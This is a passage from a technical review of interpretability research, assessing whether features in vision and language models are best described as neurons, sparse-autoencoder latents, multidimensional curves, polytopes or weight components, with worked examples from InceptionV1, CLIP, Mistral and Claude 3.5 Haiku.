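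Some of the autoencoder's latents explained neurons that the Circuits team hadn't been able to classify, such as conv2d1:44. The autoencoder broke this neuron down into latents for gradual changes in brightness at various angles, colour contrasts and more complex striped patterns. Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, most strongly when there is fur on one side, and the autoencoder seemed to separate it into a detector for boundaries in general and one for the edges of fur.

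The strongest results are about curves. Gorton drew artificial curves of many orientations and sizes, as the Circuits team had done, and measured how the latents responded. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. This is a good check on the method because those neurons are probably the best understood in the network. Other latents responded to orientations in the gaps between those the curve neurons detect.

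So mixed3b contained information about those curves, but it was spread over several neurons, and nobody studying one neuron at a time could have seen it. This supports Zoom In's use of "directions" rather than "neurons" in claim 1. There is less evidence for the new detectors than for the old ones, though, because the Circuits team traced the curve neurons forward to the neurons that use them, and Gorton's paper doesn't do this for the new latents.

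Gorton also examined 3b:359, a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. Three latents had large weights on this neuron. Two responded to one orientation each, and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties. As the penalty rose, the third latent's maximum activation fell and those of the other two grew.

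That is what we would expect if 3b:359 mixes two features. Left and right curves presumably excite different neurons alongside 3b:359, and training favors one latent that fits the whole pattern over several that add up to it, as with the car above. The result is therefore good evidence that the layer as a whole distinguishes the two curves. It doesn't show whether the next layer uses the combination, because the autoencoder is trained only on mixed3b's activations. *Zoom In* also describes a dog-head neuron that responds to two orientations, and counts that as one genuine feature.

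Gorton called her paper "a very early report". She thought her examples were representative but didn't try to show this systematically, so we don't know what share of the latents is clearer than the neurons.

She had also assumed, wrongly, that each feature would stay within the single branch whose filters suited it best. After the paper first came out, she trained an autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together. The most concentrated latents had about 80% of their positive weight on the 5 × 5 branch she had studied, others had almost none there, and many seemed to be spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, which is reassuring for her main result. But a dictionary for a single branch will miss features that only become visible when the branches are combined.

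### The later layers, and the car that nobody looked for

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) moved on to mixed4a through mixed4e and trained top-k autoencoders on whole layers from the start. Each autoencoder kept 32 latents active per input and had 16 times as many latents as its layer had neurons, so the one for mixed4d, which has 528 neurons, had 8,448 latents.

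Dictionaries this large often have many latents that never fire. Bozoukov notes that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were active. He reduced this problem by making the encoder and decoder share the same weights.

His main question was whether the branches specialise, and he found many examples suggesting that they do. In mixed4b, the latents concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch mostly respond to animals in particular poses or positions. In mixed4d and mixed4e, those in the same branch respond to particular species. Colour latents in mixed4d rely heavily on the 1 × 1 branch, whose filters cover a single position, which makes sense because recognising a colour doesn't require comparing neighbouring parts of the image.

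Bozoukov also connected latents into a circuit. Two latents in mixed4b, for animals facing left and animals facing right, feed a latent for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds three latents in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The circuit closely resembles the dog-head circuit in *Zoom In*, which also merges left and right, but it uses directions instead of neurons. Like Gorton, Bozoukov gives examples rather than scores. He says that optimised images for these layers tend to be so abstract that he needed photographs to make sense of them.

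Together, these dictionaries cover the layers containing the two most problematic examples for claim 1, the car signal in mixed4d and neuron 4e:55. Neither Gorton's paper nor Bozoukov's reports testing either example, nor do the other studies discussed below.

Zoom In's account wouldn't be difficult to test. For 4e:55, a researcher could list the latents with large weights on the neuron, as Gorton did for 3b:359, and see whether cat faces, cat legs and car fronts have separate latents. For the car circuit, they could look for a latent in mixed4d that fires for cars, check that its direction includes the dog neurons 241, 277 and 417, and calculate whether 4c:447 excites it. If the account is right, removing that latent should weaken 4e:55's response to cars without changing its response to cats. Failing to find a car latent would be only weak evidence against the account, since a larger dictionary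 might contain one.

### Splitting one neuron at a time

Black and colleagues tried to separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons without sparse autoencoders, using a version of InceptionV1 in which neuron 233 of mixed5a responds to both dog noses and metal poles. They grouped together activations that were close to one another, rather than looking for better directions. Most of the groups had a single meaning, such as a particular type of animal in mixed4c. They also found directions with a standard method for summarising a table of numbers as a few patterns, and most of these directions seemed to have a single meaning too.

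In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) started from individual neurons in Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most, clustered them by the activations of the whole layer, and averaged the activations in each cluster to get a direction. Neuron 35 in a late layer responded to apples and to sports, and the method produced one direction for each. It dropped a third group, of net-like patterns, because fewer than five images remained in it.

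Neuron 1 in the same layer responded to underwater scenes. The method either separated scuba divers from the other images or grouped them all together, depending on how far apart the researchers allowed images in a cluster to be. Nguyen and colleagues had faced the same question of what counts as one thing with their underwater neuron in AlexNet. Clustering doesn't answer it, because someone still has to use their judgement to set the distance limit.

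O'Mahony and colleagues tested the directions on eight people, three of them experts, using ten questions. The participants always spotted an image that belonged to a different direction, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The concepts came from the first eight neurons in the layer rather than being hand-picked, but the test was very small.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, pointed out a weakness in this approach. A layer's activations reflect everything in the image, including things that have nothing to do with the neuron in question. They proposed sorting the images by what caused the neuron to fire. For each neuron *i* in the layer below, they calculate

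contribution of *i* = activation of *i* × effect of a small change in *i* on the upper neuron

In the simplest case, this effect is the weight between the two neurons. For example, an upper neuron might receive input from neurons for eyes, wheels and sky, with weights of 2, 2 and 0.

| Image | Activations of eye, wheel and sky neurons | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| cat indoors | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
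| cat outdoors | 2, 0, 3 | 4, 0, 0 |
| car outdoors | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 4, 0 |

The outdoor cat's activations are closer to the outdoor car's (a distance of 2.8) than to the indoor cat's (3), because both outdoor images include sky. The two cats have identical contributions, however, and the car's are 5.7 away. O'Mahony and colleagues cluster the activations of the neuron's own layer rather than the one below, but a shared background can distort their clusters in the same way.

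Dreyer and colleagues tried this on the second-to-last layer of three versions of ResNet, a later family of image classifiers. The method split one neuron's images into hairy dogs and mazes. To compare sorting by contributions with sorting by activations, they cropped each image to the part that mattered and measured how similar the crops were using CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Sorting by contributions gave cleaner groups, and did almost as well as sorting the crops by appearance with another large vision model. They didn't test the groups on people.

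This method keeps the original neuron rather than producing directions. It counts the neuron as a dog detector when one set of inputs from the layer below drives it and as a maze detector when another set does. That fits the idea in claim 2 that circuits give features their meaning, but it fits claim 1 awkwardly, because the neuron's activation alone no longer identifies a feature. The user also has to choose the number of groups, so the method will split a pure neuron in two if that number is set to two. Like O'Mahony's method, it starts with the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly, so it can miss a meaning that appears only at lower activations.

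### Are latents clearer than neurons on average?

These studies all show that some polysemantic neurons can be split. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) tests whether latents are generally purer than neurons by scoring every neuron and latent in several layers of CLIP. The paper first rescales each unit's activations to range from 0 to 1. The unit's score is then the average similarity between pairs of images, with each pair weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. A unit that fires only for near-identical images scores close to 1.

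People mostly agreed with the score. In 1,000 questions, 71 participants saw the top images for two units and chose the set whose images looked more alike. Their choice matched the score 79% of the time overall, and 93.5% of the time when the two units' scores were very far apart.

In each of the five layers tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best latents from dictionaries no larger than the layer scored between 0.57 and 0.86. In the last layer, about 90% of the latents in such a dictionary scored higher than the original neurons. Because these dictionaries were no larger than the layer, the improvement must come from sparsity rather than size.

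A best score of 0.01 is suspiciously low, however, and the way the score works may explain much of it. Most of these activations come from CLIP's residual stream, where no ReLU sets ordinary values to zero, so an image irrelevant to a neuron can still get a weight of around 0.5 after rescaling. Suppose that 10 images out of 1,000 show parrots, that any two parrots have a similarity of 0.9, and that all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A latent that gives parrots a weight of 1 and everything else 0 scores 0.9. A neuron that gives parrots 1 and everything else 0.5 also separates them perfectly from the other images, but it scores about 0.0003 because almost half a million other pairs count toward its score.

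A unit can therefore score well by being silent most of the time, as well as by having one meaning. The residual stream also has no privileged basis, which makes its individual entries a weak baseline. InceptionV1 would be a fairer test on both counts, because its neurons come after a ReLU and a curve detector like 3b:379 is already silent most of the time. The gap between latents and neurons would probably be smaller there, but none of these studies measured it.

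*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses the same score as its main measure of interpretability for vision models. It proposes adding a sparsity penalty to top-k autoencoders, so a measure that favours sparsity itself could make its results look better than they are.

Dictionaries with purer latents also capture less of what the network represents. When Pach and colleagues allowed 20 active latents per image, the dictionary accounted for 66.8% of the variation in CLIP's activations, so it missed any features in the remaining third. When they allowed only one, the latents were purer still, but the dictionary accounted for 31.3%.

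They also tested whether the directions affect later computation, using LLaVA, in which a language model receives images through CLIP. They gave it a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they increased the value of a latent that responded to pencils, the poem gradually became about pencils. In a larger test, they fixed each of 1,000 latents in turn at 100 and asked for a one-word description of the white image. The average similarity between the answers and the images that normally activate the latent rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of images and class names score 0.185, and correct pairs score 0.283.

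This experiment is more direct evidence that a network uses such directions than anything in the InceptionV1 studies, because it changes a direction and observes the effect. But a value of 100 may be far outside a latent's normal range, so the experiment is better evidence of what these directions can do than of what they normally do when CLIP processes an ordinary photograph.

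## Is a single direction the right unit?

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains only directions, so its latents can't show that a direction is the right unit, however clear they look. Claim 1 includes the idea that features correspond to directions, which researchers now usually call the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) defines the hypothesis as the idea that a layer represents its features as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature, and cites Zoom In among its origins. The hypothesis combines two separate claims, that each feature has its own single direction and that the features present in an input add up. Most of the recent criticism is about the first.

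### Days of the week in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, let a feature consist of several numbers instead of one. With no further restriction, one could call any two unrelated features a single two-dimensional feature. To exclude such pairs, they call a feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, as the latitude and longitude of a place might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might.

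A point moving around a circle can't be split into two independent coordinates, or into two that are never nonzero together. Its coordinates are (cos *θ*, sin *θ*), where *θ* is the angle. They aren't independent, because the second must be 0 when the first is 1, and both are nonzero at most angles. Choosing other axes makes no difference.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. A dictionary could describe a circle with two directions, but both would usually have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages, so it is likely to learn many directions spread around the circle instead. They grouped latents with similar directions and looked at the shapes that each group traced out. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century arranged in order around circles. In Mistral 7B, a larger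 language model, they found the days and the months.

They then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". This is easy to compute on a circle. Seven evenly spaced days are about 51.4 degrees apart, so adding two days means turning by about 102.9 degrees. Adding seven days makes a full turn back to the same day, which can't happen on a single line because it doesn't wrap around.

| Model | Weekday problems correct | Month problems correct |
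|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic. It does about as well as guessing, which would get about 7 weekday problems and 12 month problems right. Finding a circle is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a model computes with it.

There is better evidence that the two larger models use the circle. Engels and colleagues replaced the point on the circle for one day with the point for another, and set the rest of that word's activations to their average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations with those from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points throughout the circle's plane in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

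They also repeated the test with the plane that the autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral, which they had not fitted to these problems. They measured how far the model's score for the original answer fell relative to the new one. The difference averaged −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with a plane fitted directly. Two layers earlier, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect. The autoencoder seems to have found a more stable plane than one fitted to a single set of prompts.

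Engels and colleagues found only a few multidimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know why. Most such features may have more than two dimensions, the method may miss many, or there may not be many to find.

### Olah's reply, and a test at midnight

Olah responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the definition of linearity in *Toy Models of Superposition* had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thought the second was much the deeper. It requires that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. A circular feature can meet both requirements. If *u* and *v* are orthogonal directions of length 1, its vector is

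*r* × (cos *θ* × *u* + sin *θ* × *v*)

where *r* is how strongly the feature is present and *θ* is its value, such as the day. Fix *θ*, and the vectors for different strengths lie along a single ray. Someone who wants to detect Tuesdays can still look for one direction.

Olah acknowledged that none of these rays is privileged, so treating each as a feature would give infinitely many features. He expected most interpretability research to adapt easily to multidimensional features. If features didn't combine by addition, however, researchers would have to start again, because they would have to reconsider even what a weight means.

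This is a good defence of directions as a tool, but a weaker defence of claim 1, because it is strange to call directions fundamental units when there are infinitely many of them and they vary continuously.

Olah also asked when a circle is one feature and when it is several one-dimensional features that lie in the same plane. He suggested that continuity would be evidence that it is one feature. For instance, if a model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between days would have meaning too. Engels and colleagues had found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day towards the one before it and "very late" moved it towards the one after.

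*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) examined the weekday circle more closely, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the days in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are about 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

The model then completed sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along a direction outside the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model seems to use a time of day, but represents it in a separate and fairly ordinary direction.

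Prompts that left the day uncertain didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days, and moved closer to the centre as the prompt made the two days more equally likely. This fits fairly well with Olah's rule that length represents strength.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the layer 2 activation around the circle at a constant speed. Activations in later layers changed little near each of the seven days and quickly in between. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found smooth changes, but it changed the activation in a layer close to the output, with few layers left to reshape it. In almost 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the days again formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that each context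 gave all seven days equally.

By Olah's criterion, the weekdays look more like seven features than one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues' own test also becomes less clear-cut. If all days were equally common and occupied exactly seven points, a line through any two points would contain two-sevenths of the inputs, and the test treats such a line as a sign of separate parts. But the model appears to use the days' order around the circle when it adds two days to Monday, so a list of seven directions without that order would be incomplete.

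Even that use is in some dispute. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and others (2026) showing that a model can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle to compute. According to that work's title, Llama reasons about these concepts with base-10 addition.

Weekdays may also be an unusually bad test case for continuity because there are only seven of them, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest testing colour next. They are also unsure whether low sensitivity reliably marks where natural activations lie.

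### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a better candidate for a continuous feature. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives chunks of text as numbers, without the visual layout, so it has to keep track of how many characters are already on the line.

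A sparse dictionary with 10 million entries contained ten latents for this count. Each fires over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap, with one firing from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Replacing the count within those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Erasing the dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

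A single direction could also predict the count, accounting for 98.5% of its variation. This isn't enough to show that the feature is one-dimensional, because a direction can also track a curve that mostly rises along it, as a spiral staircase rises along its central pole. Anyone who tested only that direction would probably have concluded that the model stores the count along a line.

Representing a number along a curve helps a model keep its values distinguishable. To keep 150 positions distinguishable on a straight line, the largest position would need a very long vector, which is hard for this kind of network to handle. The model also has to compare the count with the width of the line of text, and rotating the curve makes this easy.

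In a simplified example with invented numbers, each character is worth 2 degrees on a circle, so a width of 50 characters sits at 100 degrees. Part of the network turns the current count forward by 10 degrees and takes its dot product with the width, which is the cosine of the angle between them.

| Count | Line width | Angle between them after turning | Dot product on the circle | Product on a line |
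|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50° | 0.64 | 1,000 |
| 45 | 50 | 0° | 1 | 2,250 |
| 45 | 100 | 100° | −0.17 | 4,500 |

On the circle, the result peaks five characters before the end of the line of text, whereas on a straight line, multiplying the two numbers gives the largest result in the last row, with 55 characters still to go. Gurnee and colleagues found parts of the real network that turn one curve to line up with another at a small offset. Several of these parts work together, each most sensitive at a different distance from the end of the line of text.

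A weighted sum of the ten latents closely reproduced the curve, and the researchers found the curve through those latents. They had first used single directions to search for quantities they expected, without success. They call the two descriptions, latents and curve, dual, but say that breaking the curve into separate features imposes a "complexity tax", meaning the explanation is true but needlessly complicated.

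### How many curve features are there?

Gurnee and colleagues compare their ten latents to the curve detectors in vision models, which are *Zoom In*'s best-studied example. *Curve detectors* reports that each of the ten curve neurons fires less and less as a curve turns away from the neuron's preferred orientation. Orientation is a circular variable, since a curve that turns 360 degrees is back where it started, and the ten neurons may be ten samples of that one variable.

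To see what this does to the count, suppose that a neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the curve and the neuron's preferred orientation, or zero if the cosine is negative. One neuron prefers 0 degrees and the next prefers 36. As long as both are firing,

(cos *θ* + cos(*θ* − 36°)) ÷ 1.9 ≈ cos(*θ* − 18°)

The right-hand side is what a neuron preferring 18 degrees would output. So adding two neighbours and rescaling gives a direction for an orientation that has no neuron, and different proportions would give any other orientation in between. If a direction counts as a curve feature whenever it responds to something we can describe, and does so as cleanly as the neurons, then there are infinitely many curve features. We could equally say that there is one, the orientation of a curve, or ten, if we count neurons.

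Real curve detectors are less regular than this, but there is evidence that the idea applies to them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found latents that fill gaps between the neurons, as we would expect if a dictionary were sampling the same variable at other points. Gurnee and colleagues also report that Olah predicted such features would be arranged in a rippling pattern, and that Gorton then observed this in InceptionV1's curve detectors. In a rippled family, neighbouring features have similar directions, features further apart have opposing ones, and features further apart still are slightly similar again. This happens when a network packs a curve with many distinguishable points into few dimensions. The high-low frequency detectors could be a second family of this kind, since *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that they also cover 360 degrees between them.

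ReLU acts on each of the ten neurons separately, which gives their orientations a special role in the computation that the orientations in between, such as 18 degrees in the example, lack. But it is doubtful that the network required those ten orientations in particular, since they are unevenly spaced and leave two large gaps.

The evidence that curves make these neurons fire still holds, but a "curve detector at this orientation" now looks more like a point on a continuous scale than a discrete unit. Olah and colleagues partly recognised this when they grouped neurons into families and tested how the orientations were divided among the members, but claim 1 has no term for the family as a unit.

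### Dictionaries that disagree

If directions were the units of a network, we might hope that different dictionaries for the same layer would contain the same directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether dictionaries provide a complete list of features that can't be split further.

To test whether a dictionary was complete, Leask moved latents into it from a larger one. Some could replace latents it already had. Others improved its performance when added, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. To test whether latents can be split, Leask trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. Many of these directions were combinations of simpler ones, which often resembled latents from a smaller dictionary.

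The sparsity penalty helps explain why. It helps a dictionary recover a car feature spread across dog neurons, but it can also produce latents that don't match the network's own units. Suppose a network stores "red" and "car" in two orthogonal directions and treats them separately. A larger dictionary can add a third latent for red cars, pointing midway between the two. Using this latent alone adds less to the penalty than using both of the others. If red cars are common enough, training will favour the extra latent even though the network has no such unit.

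The features in a dictionary depend on its random starting weights as well as its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in those weights. With about 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. Dictionaries trained with ReLU and a sparsity penalty had more features in common than top-k dictionaries did, even at the same sparsity. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations, but that we shouldn't read it as a list of the features a model truly uses.

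Each dictionary may be finding a different part of a much longer list. If a layer had *N* features that were all equally easy to find, and each dictionary picked up 131,000 of them at random, two dictionaries would have about 131,000/*N* of their features in common. An overlap of 30% would mean about 440,000 features. Olah gives an independent reason to expect long lists. A dictionary of 13 million features for one of Anthropic's models had entries for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but the model also had information about individual coffee shops. This suggested to him that there were at least a hundred times as many features. A longer list might explain missing latents, but not why latents split into simpler ones.

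*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the disagreement matters less than one would expect from the 30% figure. The latents that reappear across training runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and many respond to rare details of spelling or wording.

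They also used artificial data with known features to show how instability can arise. When a feature occupied several dimensions, different runs found the same subspace but divided it into different latents. This is the same problem as with curves. A smooth circle has no natural place for the first direction, so two dictionaries can both describe it correctly and share no latents.

Haiku's character counts are a partial exception, since Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve of counts in much the same way. They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is zero, gives the latents a fixed starting point. If so, dictionaries should divide the orientations of curves in images less consistently, because orientations form a circle and have no natural starting point.

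The interpretability company Goodfire has drawn stronger conclusions. Its *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, also from Goodfire, answers with a qualified yes, with each latent capturing one part of a curved shape. Later Goodfire built artificial activations out of known shapes and reported that an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered them poorly, scattering each shape across many redundant latents, while its own alternative did better. But artificial data made of curved shapes favours a method designed to find them. One can also draw a smooth curve through points when nothing lies between them, as with the seven weekday clusters.

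### Regions and weights

All of these proposals define units in terms of a layer's activations and assume that a direction means much the same thing wherever it occurs. Black and colleagues questioned this assumption in 2022 and proposed regions of activation space, rather than neurons or directions, as the fundamental unit.

The idea depends on how ReLU works. A network with two inputs and two neurons might compute

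*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) + 2 × ReLU(*x*₂ − 1)

| Neurons that fire | Where this happens | What the network computes |
|---|---|---|
| neither | *x*₁ and *x*₂ at most 1 | 0 |
| the first | only *x*₁ above 1 | *x*₁ − 1 |
| the second | only *x*₂ above 1 | 2*x*₂ − 2 |
| both | both above 1 | *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 3 |

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that inputs producing the same firing pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. Within each region, the network is a weighted sum plus a constant. Raising *x*₁ changes the output in only two of the four regions, so the effect of a direction depends on which region the input is in.

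Black and colleagues call polytopes the atoms of a network and groups of neighbouring polytopes its molecules. They predicted that a polysemantic direction would pass through several regions, each with one meaning, that the boundaries between polytopes would follow boundaries between meanings, and that polytopes would show how far a direction can extend before it stops being valid. The last prediction addresses a weakness of directions. For example, when Pach and colleagues fixed latents at 100 in CLIP's image network, they may have produced activations that no ordinary photograph would.

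Polytopes are poor units on their own because there are too many of them. A layer of 528 neurons has up to 2⁵²⁸ firing patterns, each with its own polytope, although most may never occur. Researchers have to group polytopes and decide how similar two must be to belong together, much as they have to choose the size of a dictionary of directions. It seems better to treat polytopes as limits on where a direction is valid than as a replacement for directions.

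A more radical proposal is to look for units in the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits all of a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, the method estimates how much each component matters to the output and keeps only the most important few. Training adjusts the components so that those few nearly reproduce the full network's output and each component is as simple as possible.

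Take a layer with these weights and no ReLU:

| | from input 1 | from input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| to output 1 | 2 | 1 |
| to output 2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose that only two inputs ever occur, (1, 1) and (1, −1). We can write the table as the sum of two components, the first with 1.5 in all four entries and the second with 0.5 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere. For (1, 1), the first component gives the correct output, (3, 3), and the second gives zero. For (1, −1), the first gives zero and the second gives the correct output, (1, −1). Each input therefore needs only one of the two components, although it needs all four of the original weights.

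These components describe steps in the computation. A feature in the 2020 sense describes a quantity that the network has computed, and a list of such quantities doesn't show what the network does with them. Each simple component still reads its input along one direction and writes its output along another. A component can also involve several directions if the computation requires it, though this incurs a higher penalty, so one component could in principle rotate a whole circle. But the user still has to choose how many components to keep for each input and how heavily to penalise complicated ones. These choices could lead to the same disagreements that occur between dictionaries.

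### Back to neurons

Disagreement between dictionaries has also made neurons more attractive again. Neurons have their own problems, but they come with the trained network, so nobody has to choose how many there are. Together, a layer's neurons also reproduce its activations exactly, which a sparse dictionary usually doesn't.

Researchers abandoned neurons mainly because they assumed that a language model spreads each computation over so many of them that a circuit made of neurons would be too large to study. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks (2025), therefore traced circuits through the latents of sparse autoencoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, from the research organisation Transluce, challenges that assumption. Using the same benchmark for subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject), the researchers estimated how much each neuron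 contributed to the model's answer. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour, and they report that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the latents are.

This result weakens one argument for looking beyond neurons, but it is about how many neurons a circuit needs, not whether each neuron has one meaning. A neuron like 4e:55 could belong to a small circuit for recognising cats and another for recognising cars. It would be as hard to name as before, even though each circuit would be easy to trace. The finding also concerns neurons in a transformer's feedforward layers, where an activation function acts on each one, so it doesn't make the individual entries of the residual stream any more meaningful.

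Sparse latents still have practical uses. In Marks's SHIFT method, a person looked through the latents that a text classifier relied on and switched off those irrelevant to the task, which improved the classifier on new data. This requires units whose meaning a person can judge. Gao and colleagues try to get both advantages by training weight-sparse models whose neurons are easier to understand from the start.

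### Could the network do something that features leave out?

Lewis Smith doubts in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that networks represent everything as directions. In the discussion below the essay, he adds that whether features are linear is logically independent of whether people can understand them. A network might have only understandable features but store them in a more complicated form than directions, or it might use only directions, most of which nobody could understand. Claim 1 asserts both properties, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

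The best argument for directions is how much researchers have already explained with them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes linear features as the foundation for causal explanations of how language models write poems and answer simple questions. Directions also work reasonably well where they don't fully describe the representation. Ten of them rebuilt Haiku's curve, and a direction outside the weekday circle controlled the hour the train left. Researchers who found a better unit would still have to explain why directions work so well.

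Smith could accept all of this, because it supports only the weaker view that many representations are linear. His essay also discusses the difference between explicit and tacit representation, which the curve circuit may illustrate. The circuit's weights follow one pattern, which rotates from each curve detector to the next. No neuron or direction has to fire for the network to treat different orientations alike, so even a complete list of its features might omit the pattern. Yet Olah relied on this pattern when he wrote the circuit by hand.

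## How have the claims about circuits and universality held up?

The strongest support for claim 2, that people can understand the circuits connecting features, is the curve circuit that Olah and Cammarata rebuilt by hand, but that circuit covers only early layers. Olah and colleagues expected to rely more on circuits in later layers, where artificial test images are harder to make, so claim 1 depends heavily on claim 2 for features like heads and cars.

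### The dog head circuit

Zoom In's main example from the later layers is a circuit that ends in a pose-invariant dog head detector, a neuron that responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The image optimised to activate the neuron has a geometry no real dog could have, but it shows clearly what the neuron responds to, and photographs confirm it.

The circuit spans four layers of InceptionV1. Over three of them, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. Later neurons take input from both pathways. Olah and colleagues called this pattern "unioning over cases" and were somewhat surprised that training could produce it.

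The inhibition changes what the final neuron detects. In a simplified version, let *L* and *R* be the evidence in a patch for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The left pathway computes ReLU(*L* − *R*), the right pathway computes ReLU(*R* − *L*), and the final neuron adds the two outputs.

| *L* | *R* | Final neuron | Final neuron without the inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
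| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the evidence for the two directions is equally strong, as it might be for a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts. The inhibition stops the neuron from responding to the jumble, which would otherwise excite it more than a real head does. This is why Zoom In compares the circuit to XOR (exclusive or), a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inhibition in the real network may well be weaker than in this example.

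The weights also align left-facing and right-facing heads. Each pathway excites the final neuron over a region that extends from the centre in a different direction, so the two snouts can meet at the same point.

Olah and colleagues planned to return to the dog head circuit in a later article, analyse it in depth and test their theory by editing the weights. None of the nine articles in Distill's Circuits thread is about this circuit.

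The test would have been worth doing because the theory makes definite predictions. Setting the inhibitory weights to zero should make the final neuron respond strongly to jumbled heads. Cutting the left pathway should stop it from responding to heads facing left but not to heads facing right. The second prediction is less certain, because Olah and colleagues mention in a footnote that parts of a head also influence the later detectors through more direct routes that bypass both pathways. They don't say how strong these routes are. If they are strong, the neuron would still respond to left-facing heads after the cut, and the two pathways would be only part of the explanation.

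Bozoukov later found a similar merging of left-facing and right-facing animals among sparse autoencoder latents, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a lucky choice of neurons. But he studied the same network. The evidence for the dog head circuit is still that its weights make sense given what the neurons seem to detect, which is weaker than the evidence for the curve circuit.

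### Circuits with latents as nodes

Polysemantic neurons made circuits of this kind hard to read in language models. Sparse autoencoder latents were the obvious replacement for neurons, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda described a new difficulty with them in 2024. A latent is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing how one latent affects another through a layer produces either an enormous circuit or an account that mixes up what holds for one input with what holds in general.

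To trace connections through a feedforward layer, researchers developed the transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input using a wider set of latents, only a few of which are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs a layer's activations. Researchers can substitute the transcoder's latents for the layer's neurons and trace connections from latent to latent.

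Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this work in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later feedforward layers. They trained dictionaries of up to 10 million latents for a small 18-layer language model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then replaced the feedforward layers with these latents and compared the resulting model's predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the original's. For the small model, the best replacement chose the same token as the original 50% of the time. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong, as well as easy ones where it gave its prediction a probability of at least 80%.

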